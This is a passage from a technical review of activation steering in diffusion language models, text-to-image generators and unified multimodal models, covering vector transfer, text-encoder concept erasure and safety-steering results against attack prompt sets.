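The steered text was slightly more predictable to another language model in all six cases, so by this measure it was no less fluent. Activation Transport failed to make LLaDA more subjective, but the researchers used one fixed strength for each setting without searching for the best one. For Activation Transport on these two models, the strengths were between 0.25 and 0.4, so the experiments don't test whether the effect peaks at a strength near 1, as it did on Gemma2-2B.

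A second group, Lek and colleagues (2026), fitted affine maps to two LLaDA models and Dream in *An Optimal Transport View of Activation Steering In Masked Diffusion Models*. The maps match the averages and the spread of the activations. Lek and colleagues report gains in instruction following, for example 6.5 to 11.9 percentage points.

Masked diffusion offers another control that ordinary autoregression lacks, since the sampler has to choose which predictions to keep. Aigueperse and colleagues score each predicted word by deleting it and measuring how much the classifier's score for, say, negative sentiment drops. They rescale these drops to lie between 0 and 1 and mix them with the model's confidence:

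$$r = \lambda\,(\text{confidence}) + (1-\lambda)\,(\text{contribution})$$

If "the" has a confidence of 0.9 and a contribution of 0.1, and "broken" has a confidence of 0.7 and a contribution of 0.8, the sampler keeps "the" first under the usual rule ($\lambda = 1$). With $\lambda = 0.5$, the scores are 0.5 and 0.75, so it keeps "broken" first.

On LLaDA, this change of order raised negative sentiment from 0.35 to 0.63 without activation steering, a larger effect than either steering method had at the chosen strengths. Combining it with the difference of means raised negative sentiment to 0.80. A random order reached only 0.41 and made the text much less fluent, so abandoning the usual order doesn't by itself explain the gain. The method took about 49% more time in one test. It also complicates comparisons between kinds of model, because the effect of a steering vector on LLaDA depends partly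 on how the sampler chooses words.

### When a picture can still change

In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) measured how late in generation a concept can still enter an image. They began with a prompt such as "a realistic photo of a person", switched to "a realistic photo of an old person" partway through, and had a vision-language model check whether the final picture showed an old person. They repeated this with the switch at different steps, for about 800 combinations of concept and context, on five image generators.

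Time of day, weather, season, colour and unusual combinations, such as a horse in a living room, had to be added to the prompt early in generation, while attributes such as age and gender could be added later. Concepts became fixed earlier in the flow-matching models than in the older diffusion models. The experiment changed the prompt rather than the activations, but it gives a reason to expect that the best time for steering depends on both the concept and the generator.

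The steering vectors of Meral and colleagues are consistent with this. A single set for all steps gave nearly the same gain as separate sets for early and late steps. On SD3.5-M, they also fitted vectors limited to text tokens, early steps and the pass that uses the prompt. These recovered 89.5% of the gain in legible text and 73.7% of the gain in human preference, so something outside these limits evidently matters more for human preference than for legible text.

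### One vector for every step of FLUX

*SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) tested whether a steering vector has to change from one denoising step to the next. The method computes a difference of means from pairs of prompts such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style". It steers the text tokens in the 19 blocks of FLUX.1 that keep text and image tokens separate, using a different vector for each token position and block. It also changes the single vector that FLUX receives from CLIP. A gate weakens the steering when the prompt has little to do with the concept, and a small classifier adjusts the strength according to how much of the concept is still present.

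The main method computes the vectors at the first denoising step and reuses them at all the others. To check this shortcut, the researchers removed Snoopy from images, apparently using FLUX.1-schnell with its usual four steps. They measured how well the images still matched "Snoopy" with the CLIP score, where lower means better removal:

| Steps at which the blocks were steered | Snoopy score |
|---|---|
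| No steering of any kind | 28.0 |
| First two | 18.8 |
| Last two | 26.5 |
| All four, with new vectors for each step | 18.7 |
| All four, with the first step's vectors | 18.7 |

Reusing the first step's vectors did not lower the score. The last two steps contributed almost nothing, since changing only the CLIP vector, without steering in the blocks, also gave a score of 26.5.

Konovalova and colleagues describe this as "temporal invariance", but in their measurements the direction for a concept drifts between steps. Its similarity to the first step's direction was lowest at the third or fourth step for every concept they measured, and even at the second step the cosine similarity fell to 0.26 in the worst case. They cite a study by Mazur and colleagues, which attributes 89.9% of the influence on FLUX.1-schnell's output to text-token features at the first step and 5.4% at the fourth. These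 results suggest that the old vectors still work mainly because the text tokens hardly affect the image by the time the vectors are out of date.

This result may not hold for steering image patches, which keep changing until the end of generation. CASteer steers the patches and computes separate vectors for each step. Konovalova and colleagues also don't report the step-by-step comparison for FLUX.1-dev, which they ran with 28 steps, although a single set of vectors worked on that model too.

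The layers where steering worked best also differed between FLUX and LLaDA. In FLUX, steering roughly the first third of these 19 blocks lowered the Snoopy score to 21.7, while steering the last third lowered it only to 26.2. In LLaDA, the middle and late layers mattered most. A user therefore can't copy the choice of layers from one model to the other. But the concepts and edits were different, and the 19 blocks are only the first part of FLUX, so this isn't evidence of a general difference between text and images.

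Steering repeats across layers as well as across steps, so it can count the same change twice. Each block adds an update to its input. Suppose that without the concept the input is 1 and the update is 2, so the output is 3, and that with the concept the input is 4 and the update is 3, so the output is 7. Steering only the update, from 2 to 3, gives 1 + 3 = 4 instead of 7. Konovalova and colleagues therefore steer the block's output, adding the difference of 4 to get 7. But if steering an earlier block has already raised the input to 4, the output is 7 before the addition and 11 after it. Their formula is exact for one block, but across 19 blocks the overall steering strength still has to be tuned. Meral and colleagues avoid this double counting in their average-difference vectors by measuring each block with the earlier ones already steered.

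### From the fast FLUX to the slow one

Konovalova and colleagues also computed vectors on the distilled FLUX.1-schnell and added them unchanged to FLUX.1-dev. They call dev non-distilled, although Meral and colleagues note that it is distilled in another sense, to follow guidance with a single pass per step. A detector found 605 exposed body parts in dev's unsteered images, 152 with dev's own vectors, and 156 with schnell's.

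The directions for nudity in the two models had an average cosine similarity of 0.709, compared with 0.251 for a different concept. So a vector can transfer from a 4-step model to a 28-step one, at least when the two networks are closely related and share an architecture. Vectors from LLaDA, however, had no effect on Llama-3. Together, these results suggest that transfer depends less on the number of steps than on whether the two networks use similar coordinates.

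SHIFT also worked on SD3.5 after the researchers refitted it. Detections fell from 267 to 29, while the CLIP score on ordinary captions barely changed (31.76 to 31.74).

### Where the comparison is thin

The evidence on Infinity is much weaker. *VISTA* (2026) uses gradients during generation to make Infinity better at following prompts about attributes and spatial relations. Gradient steering had to be adapted first because it "cannot be applied unchanged" to next-scale models. With VISTA, Infinity-2B did better than the larger, unsteered Infinity-8B on four of the six targeted categories. *Diversity Has Always Been There in Your Visual Autoregressive Models* suppresses some components and amplifies others during generation to get more varied pictures. Both papers show that interventions during next-scale generation can work, but neither tests a fixed vector for a concept. The closest evidence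 comes from UniAR, which Zeng, Subramani and colleagues steered with vectors from text, and from safety tests on Infinity, which a later section covers.

The text models give firmer evidence that a language model doesn't have to write from left to right for simple steering to work. A difference of means reduced toxicity in Gemma2-2B, and it also changed sentiment in LLaDA and Dream-7B, which don't write from left to right. The generation procedure mainly affects when to steer and where to collect the activations. It may also affect how strong the steering has to be, but no experiment here isolates that. MidSteer needed a higher strength in Llama-2 than in SDXL, but those models differ in both modality and procedure.

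Dream-7B could help separate them. Its weights come from an autoregressive language model, so researchers could steer both models towards the same concept and compare how strongly each must be steered. The studies of masked diffusion discussed here cover only a few models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters, and none makes this comparison.

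## How much of the control over images passes through the text encoder?

Text-to-image generators use a language network to encode prompts, so steering methods may carry over from text to images for a mundane reason. Researchers may have just steered a language model again, and the picture changed because the denoiser received a different encoding of the prompt.

If the denoiser and starting noise are fixed, a prompt can affect the image only through the text encoder's output, so changing that output can do at least as much as rewording the prompt. It is less obvious whether steering the encoder works as well as steering the denoiser, and whether the two work for the same reason.

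### Where the text side ends

A method can steer the encoder, the text tokens inside the denoiser, or the image positions, but under joint attention the last two are hard to separate. For the blocks of FLUX.1 that keep text and image tokens separate, Konovalova and colleagues write the update to the text tokens as

$$X_{\text{text}}^{\ell+1} = X_{\text{text}}^{\ell} + R_{\text{text}}\big(X_{\text{text}}^{\ell},\, X_{\text{image}}^{\ell};\, e\big)$$

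Here $X_{\text{text}}^{\ell}$ and $X_{\text{image}}^{\ell}$ are the activations entering block $\ell$, and $e$ combines the denoising step with the single vector that FLUX receives from CLIP. After one block, the text tokens already depend on the unfinished image. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) infers from this design that the text tokens contain information about the image's current state, which later layers can use to refine the image.

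So the deflating explanation fits only the encoder without qualification.

### Sliders made from prompt vectors

The simplest test is to steer only the text encoder's output. Ekin and Gandelsman (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, did this to build sliders that control attributes such as how broadly a person smiles. A language model first writes contrasting prompts about smiling and frowning people. The method then averages the encoder's vectors for the words that express each side of the contrast, and subtracts one average from the other. It adds the resulting steering vector to the vectors of selected tokens in a new prompt.

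The effect of steering depends on which tokens are steered. Many experiments on language models use the last token, but a denoiser receives the vectors for all tokens, and the information is spread over them. Ekin and Gandelsman therefore use a small language model to pick the relevant words, such as "man" for a smile. They score an edit by how much it raises a vision-language model's rating of how well the picture shows the desired attribute. On FLUX.1-dev, the score was 0.15 for steering only the first token, 0.38 for the selected tokens, and 0.44 for all tokens. But steering all tokens also changed the picture much more, with a visual distance from the original of 0.34, compared with 0.20 for the selected tokens.

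The table compares this with other ways of making sliders:

| Method | What it changes | Generator | Edit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ekin and Gandelsman | Encoder output | FLUX.1-dev | 0.38 |
| Flux Slider | Weights, by training | FLUX.1-dev | 0.36 |
| SAEdit | Encoder output, with a trained add-on | FLUX.1-dev | 0.18 |
| FluxSpace | Activations in the denoiser | FLUX.1-dev | 0.15 |
| Ekin and Gandelsman | Encoder output | Qwen-Image-Edit | 0.63 |
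| Kontinuous Kontext | Trained strength control | FLUX Kontext | 0.48 |
| SliderEdit | Weights, by training | FLUX Kontext | 0.75 |

On the same generator, adding a vector to the prompt did better than FluxSpace's edits inside the denoiser and about as well as training a separate weight change for each concept. FluxSpace scored low partly because it changed the pictures less. The last three rows are harder to interpret because they involve two different generators.

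The method still needs the images to set the steering strength. It generates about 14 images per prompt and adjusts the strengths until neighbouring images differ by similar amounts. The encoder's vectors provide a first guess at the range of strengths, but they do not determine how much the denoiser's output will change.

Ekin and Gandelsman also found a case where encoder steering doesn't work. Their base model drew a hand with five fingers whether the prompt asked for five or six. The encoder can represent the difference between the two phrases, but a vector between them is useless if the denoiser draws five fingers for both.

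### Erasing a concept from the encoder alone

Concept erasure is a harder test than a slider, because the user may explicitly ask for the content in the prompt. Two recent methods retrain the text encoder and leave the denoiser frozen. They change weights rather than activations, but they show how much control the encoder has by itself.

Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, introduce HiRM, which retrains only the first layer block of the CLIP encoder. Earlier work had traced visual attributes to that block. But when Lee and colleagues pushed the first block's own output towards random vectors, image quality collapsed. The CLIP score on ordinary captions fell from 0.310 to 0.187, probably because many concepts share those early features. HiRM instead measures its error at the encoder's last block.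 One version minimises

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|h_t - c\,\hat r_t\big\|^2$$

where $h_t$ is the last block's vector for token $t$ of a prompt about the unwanted concept, $\hat r_t$ is a random vector of length one, and $c$ sets its size. The encoder learns to output noise for such prompts. A second version replaces the random target with a meaningful one, such as "painting" for "Van Gogh".

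On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the random version reduced the share of images with nudity from 17.8% to 0.96% on I2P, a collection of 4,703 real user prompts, and from 67.9% to 8.0% on MMA-Diffusion, a set of prompts optimised to produce nudity. The meaningful target reduced these shares to 0.66% and 3.3%. The CLIP score on ordinary captions fell from 0.315 to 0.304 with the random version and 0.306 with the meaningful target. Some methods that retrain the denoiser resisted attacks better, but with ESD, a well-known one, 57.4% of images on MMA-Diffusion still contained nudity.

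The success of random targets weakens the case for treating erasure as evidence of a concept direction. The denoiser stops generating nudity when the relevant prompt vectors become meaningless, so the encoder doesn't have to move them in any particular direction.

In *TEA*, Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) train the text encoder against a discriminator, a small network trained to distinguish prompts that contain the concept from similar prompts that don't. The encoder learns to make the token vectors of the two kinds of prompt indistinguishable, while a second term in the objective keeps the vectors for harmless prompts close to their original values. The training set has 250 pairs of prompts, such as one describing a topless woman in a garden and one describing a woman in a summer dress in the same garden. Training takes about five seconds on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

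The justification puts the deflating explanation into mathematical form. Let $R_c$ be the chance that a prompt with the concept leads to an image with the concept, and let $R_0$ be the same chance for prompts without it. Then

$$R_c \le R_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d$$

where $\tfrac12 d$ is the largest gap that any allowed classifier can achieve between how often it flags the encoder's outputs for the two kinds of prompt. Suppose clothed prompts lead to nudity 1% of the time, and the best classifier flags 30% of the nude prompts and 25% of the clothed ones. Nude prompts can then lead to nudity at most 6% of the time. The denoiser receives only the encoder's output, so it can't treat two groups of prompts differently if their outputs have the same distribution.

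This gives reason to expect success in practice but doesn't guarantee it. The allowed classifiers must include ones that predict what the denoiser will draw, and the bound doesn't cover prompts unlike those in the two groups. Farashah and colleagues checked separability with a linear classifier on averaged token vectors, which is cruder than a denoiser. Nude and clothed prompts became harder to separate at every layer of the encoder, especially the last ones, but remained partly separable.

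With the retrained encoder, the attack success rate, averaged over three sets of attack prompts, fell from 92.58% to 1.14% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 42.79% to 7.49% on Stable Diffusion 3.5. CLIP scores (multiplied by 100) fell slightly, from 31.45 to 30.72 and from 32.25 to 31.13. On I2P, the retrained encoder left 8 detections of exposed body parts, a reduction of more than 99%. I2P prompts often imply nudity without being written as attacks, so the encoder can also block content that a prompt only suggests.

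When Farashah and colleagues trained only on the words that express the concept, attack success on MMA-Diffusion rose from 1.2% to 28.3%. In "a nude woman in a forest", attention inside the encoder copies information about "nude" into the vectors for "woman" and "forest". The denoiser can use those vectors even if the one for "nude" has become harmless. Ekin and Gandelsman could steer just a few words because they wanted a gentle change, but removing a concept reliably requires changing the vectors for the rest of the prompt too.

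### Moving an edited encoder to another generator

If the control is in the encoder, it should move with the encoder. Both groups tested this on FLUX.1-dev without any further training.

Lee and colleagues replaced only FLUX's CLIP encoder, which supplies a single vector for the whole prompt, and left the other encoder, T5-XXL, to process every word as usual. On one set of attack prompts from Ring-A-Bell, a tool that builds prompts to evoke nudity, the share of images with nudity fell from 88.4% to 37.9%, while the CLIP score on ordinary captions stayed at 0.308. But when Konovalova and colleagues changed only this vector to remove Snoopy from FLUX's images, Snoopy's score hardly changed. A vector that summarises the whole prompt may matter more for a general property such as nudity than for a particular character, though the two studies changed the vector in different ways.

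Some of the control was clearly outside the CLIP encoder. CA, which retrains FLUX's denoiser, left 11.6% on the same prompts. ESD left 41.1%, but adding the HiRM encoder reduced this to 12.6%. If all the control had been in the CLIP encoder, ESD with HiRM would have given about the same result as HiRM alone.

Farashah and colleagues replaced both encoders, using the CLIP and T5-XXL encoders they had trained for Stable Diffusion 3.5. The average attack success rate on FLUX.1-dev fell from 66.2% to 24.5%. They noticed that NudeNet, the detector behind these figures, was flagging the shoulders and midriffs of clothed people, so they also rated the images with LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained for safety assessment:

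| Attack prompts | NudeNet, original | NudeNet, new encoders | LlavaGuard, original | LlavaGuard, new encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | 67.9% | 12.2% | 11.5% | 0.3% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 72.2% | 48.1% | 46.8% | 16.5% |
| P4D | 58.7% | 13.2% | 20.7% | 0.8% |

With either judge, the encoders kept most of their effect in a denoiser they had never been paired with during training. But the numbers depend heavily on how they are measured. Lee and colleagues report 25.4% for the original FLUX.1-dev on MMA-Diffusion, while Farashah and colleagues report 67.9% with the same detector and threshold, so it is safer to compare figures within a study than between studies.

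In both methods, the denoiser can still draw the erased content, so anyone who restores the original encoder gets the original generator back.

### A safety direction from Llama

The two erasure studies used the same encoder before and after the move. Poppi and colleagues instead took the direction from a different language model, to try to reuse safety work on language models for images.

They started with 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts from a dataset that Chrabąszcz and colleagues had built. In one pair, the safe prompt describes a man lying still on a city pavement at night, and the unsafe prompt describes him as a bloodied corpse. They ran the prompts through Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B or Qwen3.5-9B and averaged each prompt's last-layer activations over its tokens. They then subtracted the mean for the unsafe prompts from the mean for the safe prompts, which gave a vector $v_s$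 that points from unsafe to safe.

To translate this vector into the target's coordinates, Poppi and colleagues ran 27,000 harmless texts from Wikipedia and image captions through both the source model and the generator's text encoder. They used most of these to fit a map $W$ from one set of activations to the other, and kept the rest for checking. They tried three kinds of map:

- A rotation, which lines up the two clouds of points as well as possible without stretching them.
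- Ridge regression, a linear map that can also stretch and squeeze, with a penalty on large weights.
- A small neural network.

The target encoder processed no unsafe text at this stage, but a linear map can still translate an unsafe direction if harmless texts vary along the same dimensions. For example, the difference between a sleeping man and a corpse presumably has components, such as injury or the colour red, that also occur in ordinary writing.

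The map may shrink or lengthen a vector arbitrarily, so the method sets the length separately:

$$v_t = \beta\,\|v_s\|\,\frac{W v_s}{\|W v_s\|}$$

Here $\beta$ is the typical length of a harmless text's activation in the target divided by its typical length in the source, after subtracting each network's average. If these lengths are 50 and 10, then $\beta$ is 5, and a safety vector of length 2 in Llama becomes one of length 10 in the encoder. Without this rescaling, the transferred vectors had a weaker and less consistent effect on FLUX.1-schnell.

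During generation, the method adds $\alpha v_t$ to the encoder's output for every token. The table gives the attack success rate on the I2P prompts, with the CLIP score on harmless captions in brackets. An image counted as unsafe if it was flagged by either a nudity detector or a detector for broader content such as gore. The strength $\alpha$ was 3 for Z-Image-Turbo and 5 for the others.

| Vector | FLUX.1-schnell | FLUX.1-dev | Qwen-Image | Z-Image-Turbo |
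|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% (0.319) | 28.6% (0.309) | 38.4% (0.332) | 30.4% (0.319) |
| Random | 28.1% (0.313) | 29.9% (0.306) | 22.2% (0.279) | 17.1% (0.274) |
| From the target's own encoder | 8.5% (0.306) | 9.6% (0.296) | 16.3% (0.318) | 9.1% (0.288) |
| Llama, rotation | 3.8% (0.308) | 3.5% (0.284) | 8.7% (0.297) | 0.2% (0.249) |
| Llama, regression | 11.0% (0.306) | 12.4% (0.297) | 17.1% (0.319) | 10.5% (0.287) |
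| Mistral, regression | 10.6% (0.303) | 11.8% (0.296) | 17.4% (0.317) | 10.8% (0.287) |
| Qwen3.5, regression | 15.0% (0.312) | 16.1% (0.303) | 15.1% (0.317) | 10.1% (0.287) |

With regression, the vectors from Llama and Mistral came within three percentage points of the vector computed from unsafe prompts in the target's own encoder, at almost the same CLIP scores. The small neural network did no better, so for this purpose a linear map captures most of what the networks have in common.

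Of the three sources, Qwen3.5 was the weakest for the two FLUX models but slightly better than the others for Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, whose encoders belong to the Qwen family. Its lead on those two models is only a point or two, but it is consistent with related networks being easier to translate between.

Rotation gave lower attack success rates than the target's own vector, which Poppi and colleagues describe as an upper bound. On FLUX.1-schnell with Llama, it did not lower the CLIP score. On Z-Image-Turbo, the attack success rate was only 0.2%, but the CLIP score was 0.249, lower than with a random vector, so many of those images were probably safe because they no longer matched their prompts. The comparison also uses the same $\alpha$ for both vectors but does not match the distance moved. A transferred vector gets its length from the source model, so it may simply steer more strongly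 than the target's own.

The random vectors, used as a control, had almost no effect on the FLUX models, but they removed over 40% of the unsafe images on Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo by damaging the output in general. A lower attack success rate on those two generators is therefore weak evidence by itself. The regression vectors pass a stricter test because on both generators they left fewer unsafe images than the random vectors and kept a higher CLIP score.

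Results on 1,000 MMA-Diffusion prompts were similar. With Llama and rotation, attack success fell from 21.1% to 2.0% on FLUX.1-dev and from 30.3% to 2.2% on Qwen-Image. The native vectors reduced it to 2.7% and 6.7%, respectively. For the video generator Wan2.2, Poppi and colleagues report a drop from about 75% to 7% on 286 unsafe prompts, but the 75% was measured at a strength of −3, which steers towards unsafe content. The improvement over ordinary generation is therefore smaller than this drop.

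Larger source models did not produce stronger vectors. Llama 3.1-70B and Mixtral-8x7B preserved image quality better than smaller models from the same families but left more unsafe images, while Qwen3.5-27B behaved much like the 9B version. Separate vectors for categories such as violence and hate balanced safety and image quality better than one general vector, at least when the method was given each prompt's category in advance.

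In every target model, Poppi and colleagues steered the text encoder: T5-XXL in the FLUX models (they left CLIP alone), Qwen2.5-VL in Qwen-Image, Qwen3 in Z-Image-Turbo, and UMT5-XXL, a multilingual relative of T5, in Wan2.2. All of these encoders are language networks or contain one. So although the paper presents the result as transfer across modalities, the direction went from one language network to another, and the denoisers, which make the picture, processed the steered prompt vectors as they would any others. The result does not show that the denoisers represent safety the way Llama does. It is still useful, because a developer could protect a new image generator without collecting unsafe prompts for it.

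### Steering the text tokens inside the denoiser

*Semantic Steering for Controllable Generation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the text encoder unchanged and steers its tokens after they enter the denoiser. It steers text tokens rather than image tokens partly because it is much easier to find the ones that express a concept. Stable Diffusion 3.5 has only 154 or 333 text tokens, compared with 4,096 image tokens for a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

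To decide which blocks to use, they added random noise to one block of the denoiser at a time. Noise in an early block made the picture unrecognisable, noise in a middle block disturbed the main subject, such as Taylor Swift's face, and noise in a late block changed only fine details. They therefore computed a difference vector from the text tokens at block 10 of 24, halfway through denoising, using prompt pairs such as "a photo of Taylor Swift" and the same prompt with an unnamed woman. They added this one vector to all text tokens in blocks 3 to 10 at every step.

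A celebrity detector recognised the person in 60.2% of the original images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and in 2.0% of the steered ones. On FLUX.1-dev, the share fell from 61.3% to 1.4%. The choice of blocks was decisive:

| Blocks steered in Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Celebrity recognised |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2% |
| Several early blocks | 32.2% |
| Several middle blocks | 54.7% |
| Several late blocks | 64.7% |
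| Early and middle blocks (3 to 10) | 2.0% |

Li and colleagues explain that early blocks set up the structure of the picture, and that steering them alone creates a conflict with the unsteered text tokens in later blocks. The size of the total change may also contribute. Each added vector stays in the running sum, so steering eight blocks in a row produces a larger total change than steering only a few.

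A separate vector for each block worked slightly less well than the single vector from block 10, leaving 2.9% recognisable. The direction for a celebrity must therefore be fairly stable across the first ten blocks, even though the text tokens take in information from the image. On FLUX.1-schnell, Konovalova and colleagues' method, which also steers these tokens, reduced nudity detections on the I2P prompts from 612 to 105.

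These methods fit a looser version of the deflating explanation. The steered tokens come from a language network and still guide the picture, but the denoiser has already processed them with its own weights. The RL experiments of Meral and colleagues also fit this version. Most of the improvement in SD3.5-M's images depended on the text tokens inside the denoiser, although the encoder was unchanged.

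### Encoder against denoiser

Using Z-Image and the autoregressive model Infinity, Chrabąszcz and colleagues compared steering only the text encoder, only the image-generating network, or both. Their method, Conditioned Activation Transport, replaces the steering vector with a small neural network that moves unsafe activations towards safe ones.

| Steered part | Z-Image: unsafe | Z-Image: CLIP score | Infinity: unsafe | Infinity: CLIP score |
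|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.91% | 0.35 | 31.74% | 0.33 |
| Text encoder | 2.17% | 0.32 | 30.43% | 0.32 |
| Image network | 35.65% | 0.34 | 33.04% | 0.32 |
| Both | 6.96% | 0.33 | 4.78% | 0.32 |

Chrabąszcz and colleagues conclude that safety requires steering both the text encoder and the image network, and that steering the encoder alone brings only "marginal ASR gains". This is true of Infinity but not of Z-Image, where steering the encoder alone gave the best safety result of the three and adding the image network made it worse. The percentages match a test set of 230 prompts, a tenth of the dataset, so the difference between 2.17% and 6.96% is 5 unsafe images against 16. The sample is small, but it doesn't support the claim that Z-Image needs both.

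For Z-Image, then, the evidence favors the deflating explanation. Nearly all the benefit came from steering Qwen3, while steering the image network increased the number of unsafe images by four. Poppi and colleagues' results on Z-Image-Turbo also suggest that this family of generators responds strongly to changes in its encoder.

In Infinity, by contrast, steering either the text encoder or the image network alone had almost no effect, but steering both removed about 85% of the unsafe images. If the two effects were independent, steering both should also have had almost no effect. Either part alone may be enough to keep the unsafe content in the picture. A weakly steered prompt may still contain enough of the request for the image network to complete it, and an unchanged prompt may counteract steering in the image network.

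The settings could also explain the result. Both single-part tests used the strength and gate that had worked best for steering the two parts together. For Infinity, this meant half strength and a gate that allows steering only when activations fall within the range seen in unsafe examples. Steering the encoder alone at full strength might have worked much better, as it did on Z-Image, where there was no gate.

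Steering the image network may have failed because Chrabąszcz and colleagues steered only the second half of its layers, not because image activations are poor targets. They avoided the early layers because steering those ruined the images. In the experiments on FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, late blocks were the least effective place to steer text tokens. The main stack of Z-Image's denoiser also processes text tokens as well as image patches, so the test compares steering the encoder with steering the denoiser, not strictly text with image.

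Other methods have succeeded inside the denoiser while the encoder's output stayed the same. CASteer is a borderline case because the cross-attention outputs it steers are mixtures of transformed prompt vectors, so it may work by filtering the prompt as it enters the denoiser. Activation Transport is harder to explain this way. In SDXL, it steered layers that process image positions, and it removed the pink elephant while the encoder was still supplying the vectors for "pink elephant" at every step. Together with the face generators that have no text encoder, these results show that steering an image generator doesn't always amount to steering a language model.

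## Is the direction itself shared, or only the method for finding it?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers refitted a method to each new model. A stricter test is to compute a vector for "happy" from sentences and add it, unchanged, to a model's activations for a picture.

Zeng and colleagues ran this test in both directions on three unified multimodal models: UniAR (8 billion parameters), Emu3.5 (34 billion) and Liquid (7 billion). The models differ mainly in how they turn pictures into tokens. UniAR uses a vision encoder already aligned with language, whereas Emu3.5 and Liquid use tokenizers trained to reconstruct pixels.

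### Adding a text vector to image tokens

For each of eight concepts, Zeng and colleagues built 100 sentence pairs like those described earlier and 100 image pairs. For each image pair, a generator drew a neutral picture, and an editing model changed it towards each end of the concept while leaving the rest unchanged. The researchers inspected all the image pairs, found that fewer than 5% of the edits had failed, and redid those.

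They scaled each difference of means to length one and added it to a block of neighbouring layers at an early, middle or late depth. When the model generated an image, they steered only the image tokens, not the prompt. Any effect on the picture therefore can't come from a change in how the prompt was encoded, whereas such a change was the likely explanation for many of the results on diffusion models.

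A language model judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, compared each steered output with the unsteered output for the same prompt, without knowing which was which, and picked the one that showed more of a named quality, such as happiness. The quality was chosen at random from the two ends of the concept, so the judge couldn't do well just by recognising signs of steering. A tie counted as a failure. The judge agreed reasonably well with human reviewers (a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

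Averaging the share of correct answers over all strengths gives each vector a score between 0 and 1. Recovery compares the scores of two vectors on the same kind of output:

$$\text{recovery on images} = \frac{\text{score of the text vector on images}}{\text{score of the image vector on images}}$$

If the image vector scores 0.8 on images and the text vector scores 0.6, recovery on images is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. Recovery on text is the image vector's score on text divided by the text vector's score.

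At UniAR's middle layers, image vectors recovered 74% of the effect on text, compared with the 84% already mentioned for text vectors on images. The 84% average includes left/right, for which the text vector recovered only 7%, but the 74% average leaves it out because even text vectors hardly affected left/right in text. On the other seven concepts, text vectors recovered 95% of the effect on images and image vectors recovered 74% of the effect on text, so the transfer is more lopsided than the original averages suggest.

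These are the average recoveries over the three models and three depths:

| Concept | Text vector on images | Image vector on text |
|---|---|---|
| Sad/happy | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Young/old | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Clean/dirty | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Peaceful/chaotic | 1.06 | 0.70 |
| Small/large | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| Far/near | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Left/right | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Blue/red | 0.97 | 0.88 |

Size transferred well into images but poorly into text. Distance is just as visual and transferred well in both directions, so size being a visual concept doesn't alone explain the difference. Left/right mostly failed even without transfer, with the partial exception of image vectors on UniAR's own images. Averaging over image tokens captures position poorly, and image generators have trouble with spatial relations anyway.

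### Recoveries above 1

On Emu3.5 and Liquid, text vectors had average recoveries of 1.10 and 1.20 on images, so they did better than vectors from images. These recoveries are high mostly because the image vectors used as the baseline were weak. At the middle layers, image vectors scored 0.83 on UniAR's images but only 0.44 on Emu3.5's and 0.43 on Liquid's. Emu3.5's average recovery at those layers was 1.23, which corresponds to a score of roughly 0.54 for the text vectors, while UniAR's recovery of 0.84 corresponds to roughly 0.70. The text vectors were therefore stronger on UniAR, despite its lower recovery.

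Zeng and colleagues suspect that the image tokens explain UniAR's better results. Tokens designed to reconstruct pixels may give a poor average for a concept like age. Some of the image vectors in Emu3.5 and Liquid were also unstable. For emotion and left/right, vectors computed from two random halves of the image pairs had cosine similarities of 0.45 to 0.84, while all the other vectors reached at least 0.91.

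Recovery also doesn't compare vectors at equal strength. For each setting, the researchers chose a range of strengths that ended just after the outputs broke down. The range went up to 10 for image vectors and 15 for text vectors on UniAR's images, and up to 1.5 and 5 on Emu3.5's. Text vectors needed, or at least tolerated, higher strengths. A recovery of 84% therefore means that a text vector can do most of what an image vector can when each has a suitable range, which is a weaker claim than being 84% as effective per unit of strength.

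Sentence pairs are still the more practical choice for steering Emu3.5 or Liquid, because they are much easier to make than matched image pairs and gave better vectors.

### Formal clothes and blurry sentences

Emotion and age appear in both words and pictures, so a model has many chances to connect the two. Zeng and colleagues also tested UniAR with concepts that belong mainly to one modality. They made a formality vector from sentences such as "I need to go" and "I gotta go", which don't describe how anything looks. When they added it to image tokens, people appeared in suits and dress shoes, and laundry was neatly stacked. The opposite direction made scenes warmer and more cluttered.

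A vector from English sentences to French ones put a mansard roof on a house and turned the writing on posters into made-up French-looking words. A vector from English to Chinese worked less well and mostly added lettering.

A resolution vector made by pixelating images also affected text when added to UniAR. Prompted to describe a day in the city with a view from a window, the steered model wrote about a "blurry" view and added "I'm not sure what I'm doing". Its answer had 36 words, compared with 65 without steering. Other vectors of the same size, including random ones, left answers at 57 to 73 words, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the shortening. A camera-height vector steered images cleanly but barely affected free text. It changed the probabilities of "above" and "below" without changing the most likely next word.

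These are selected examples, and the researchers dropped two concepts because they couldn't make usable image pairs. The examples are still informative because the training pairs for formality and French contained no visual cue. UniAR must have learned to associate formal language with formal clothes elsewhere, presumably from captions and pictures in its training data. The vector carried this association into the image, so a user who steers with text should expect side effects that don't appear in the sentence pairs.

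### Separate regions with parallel differences

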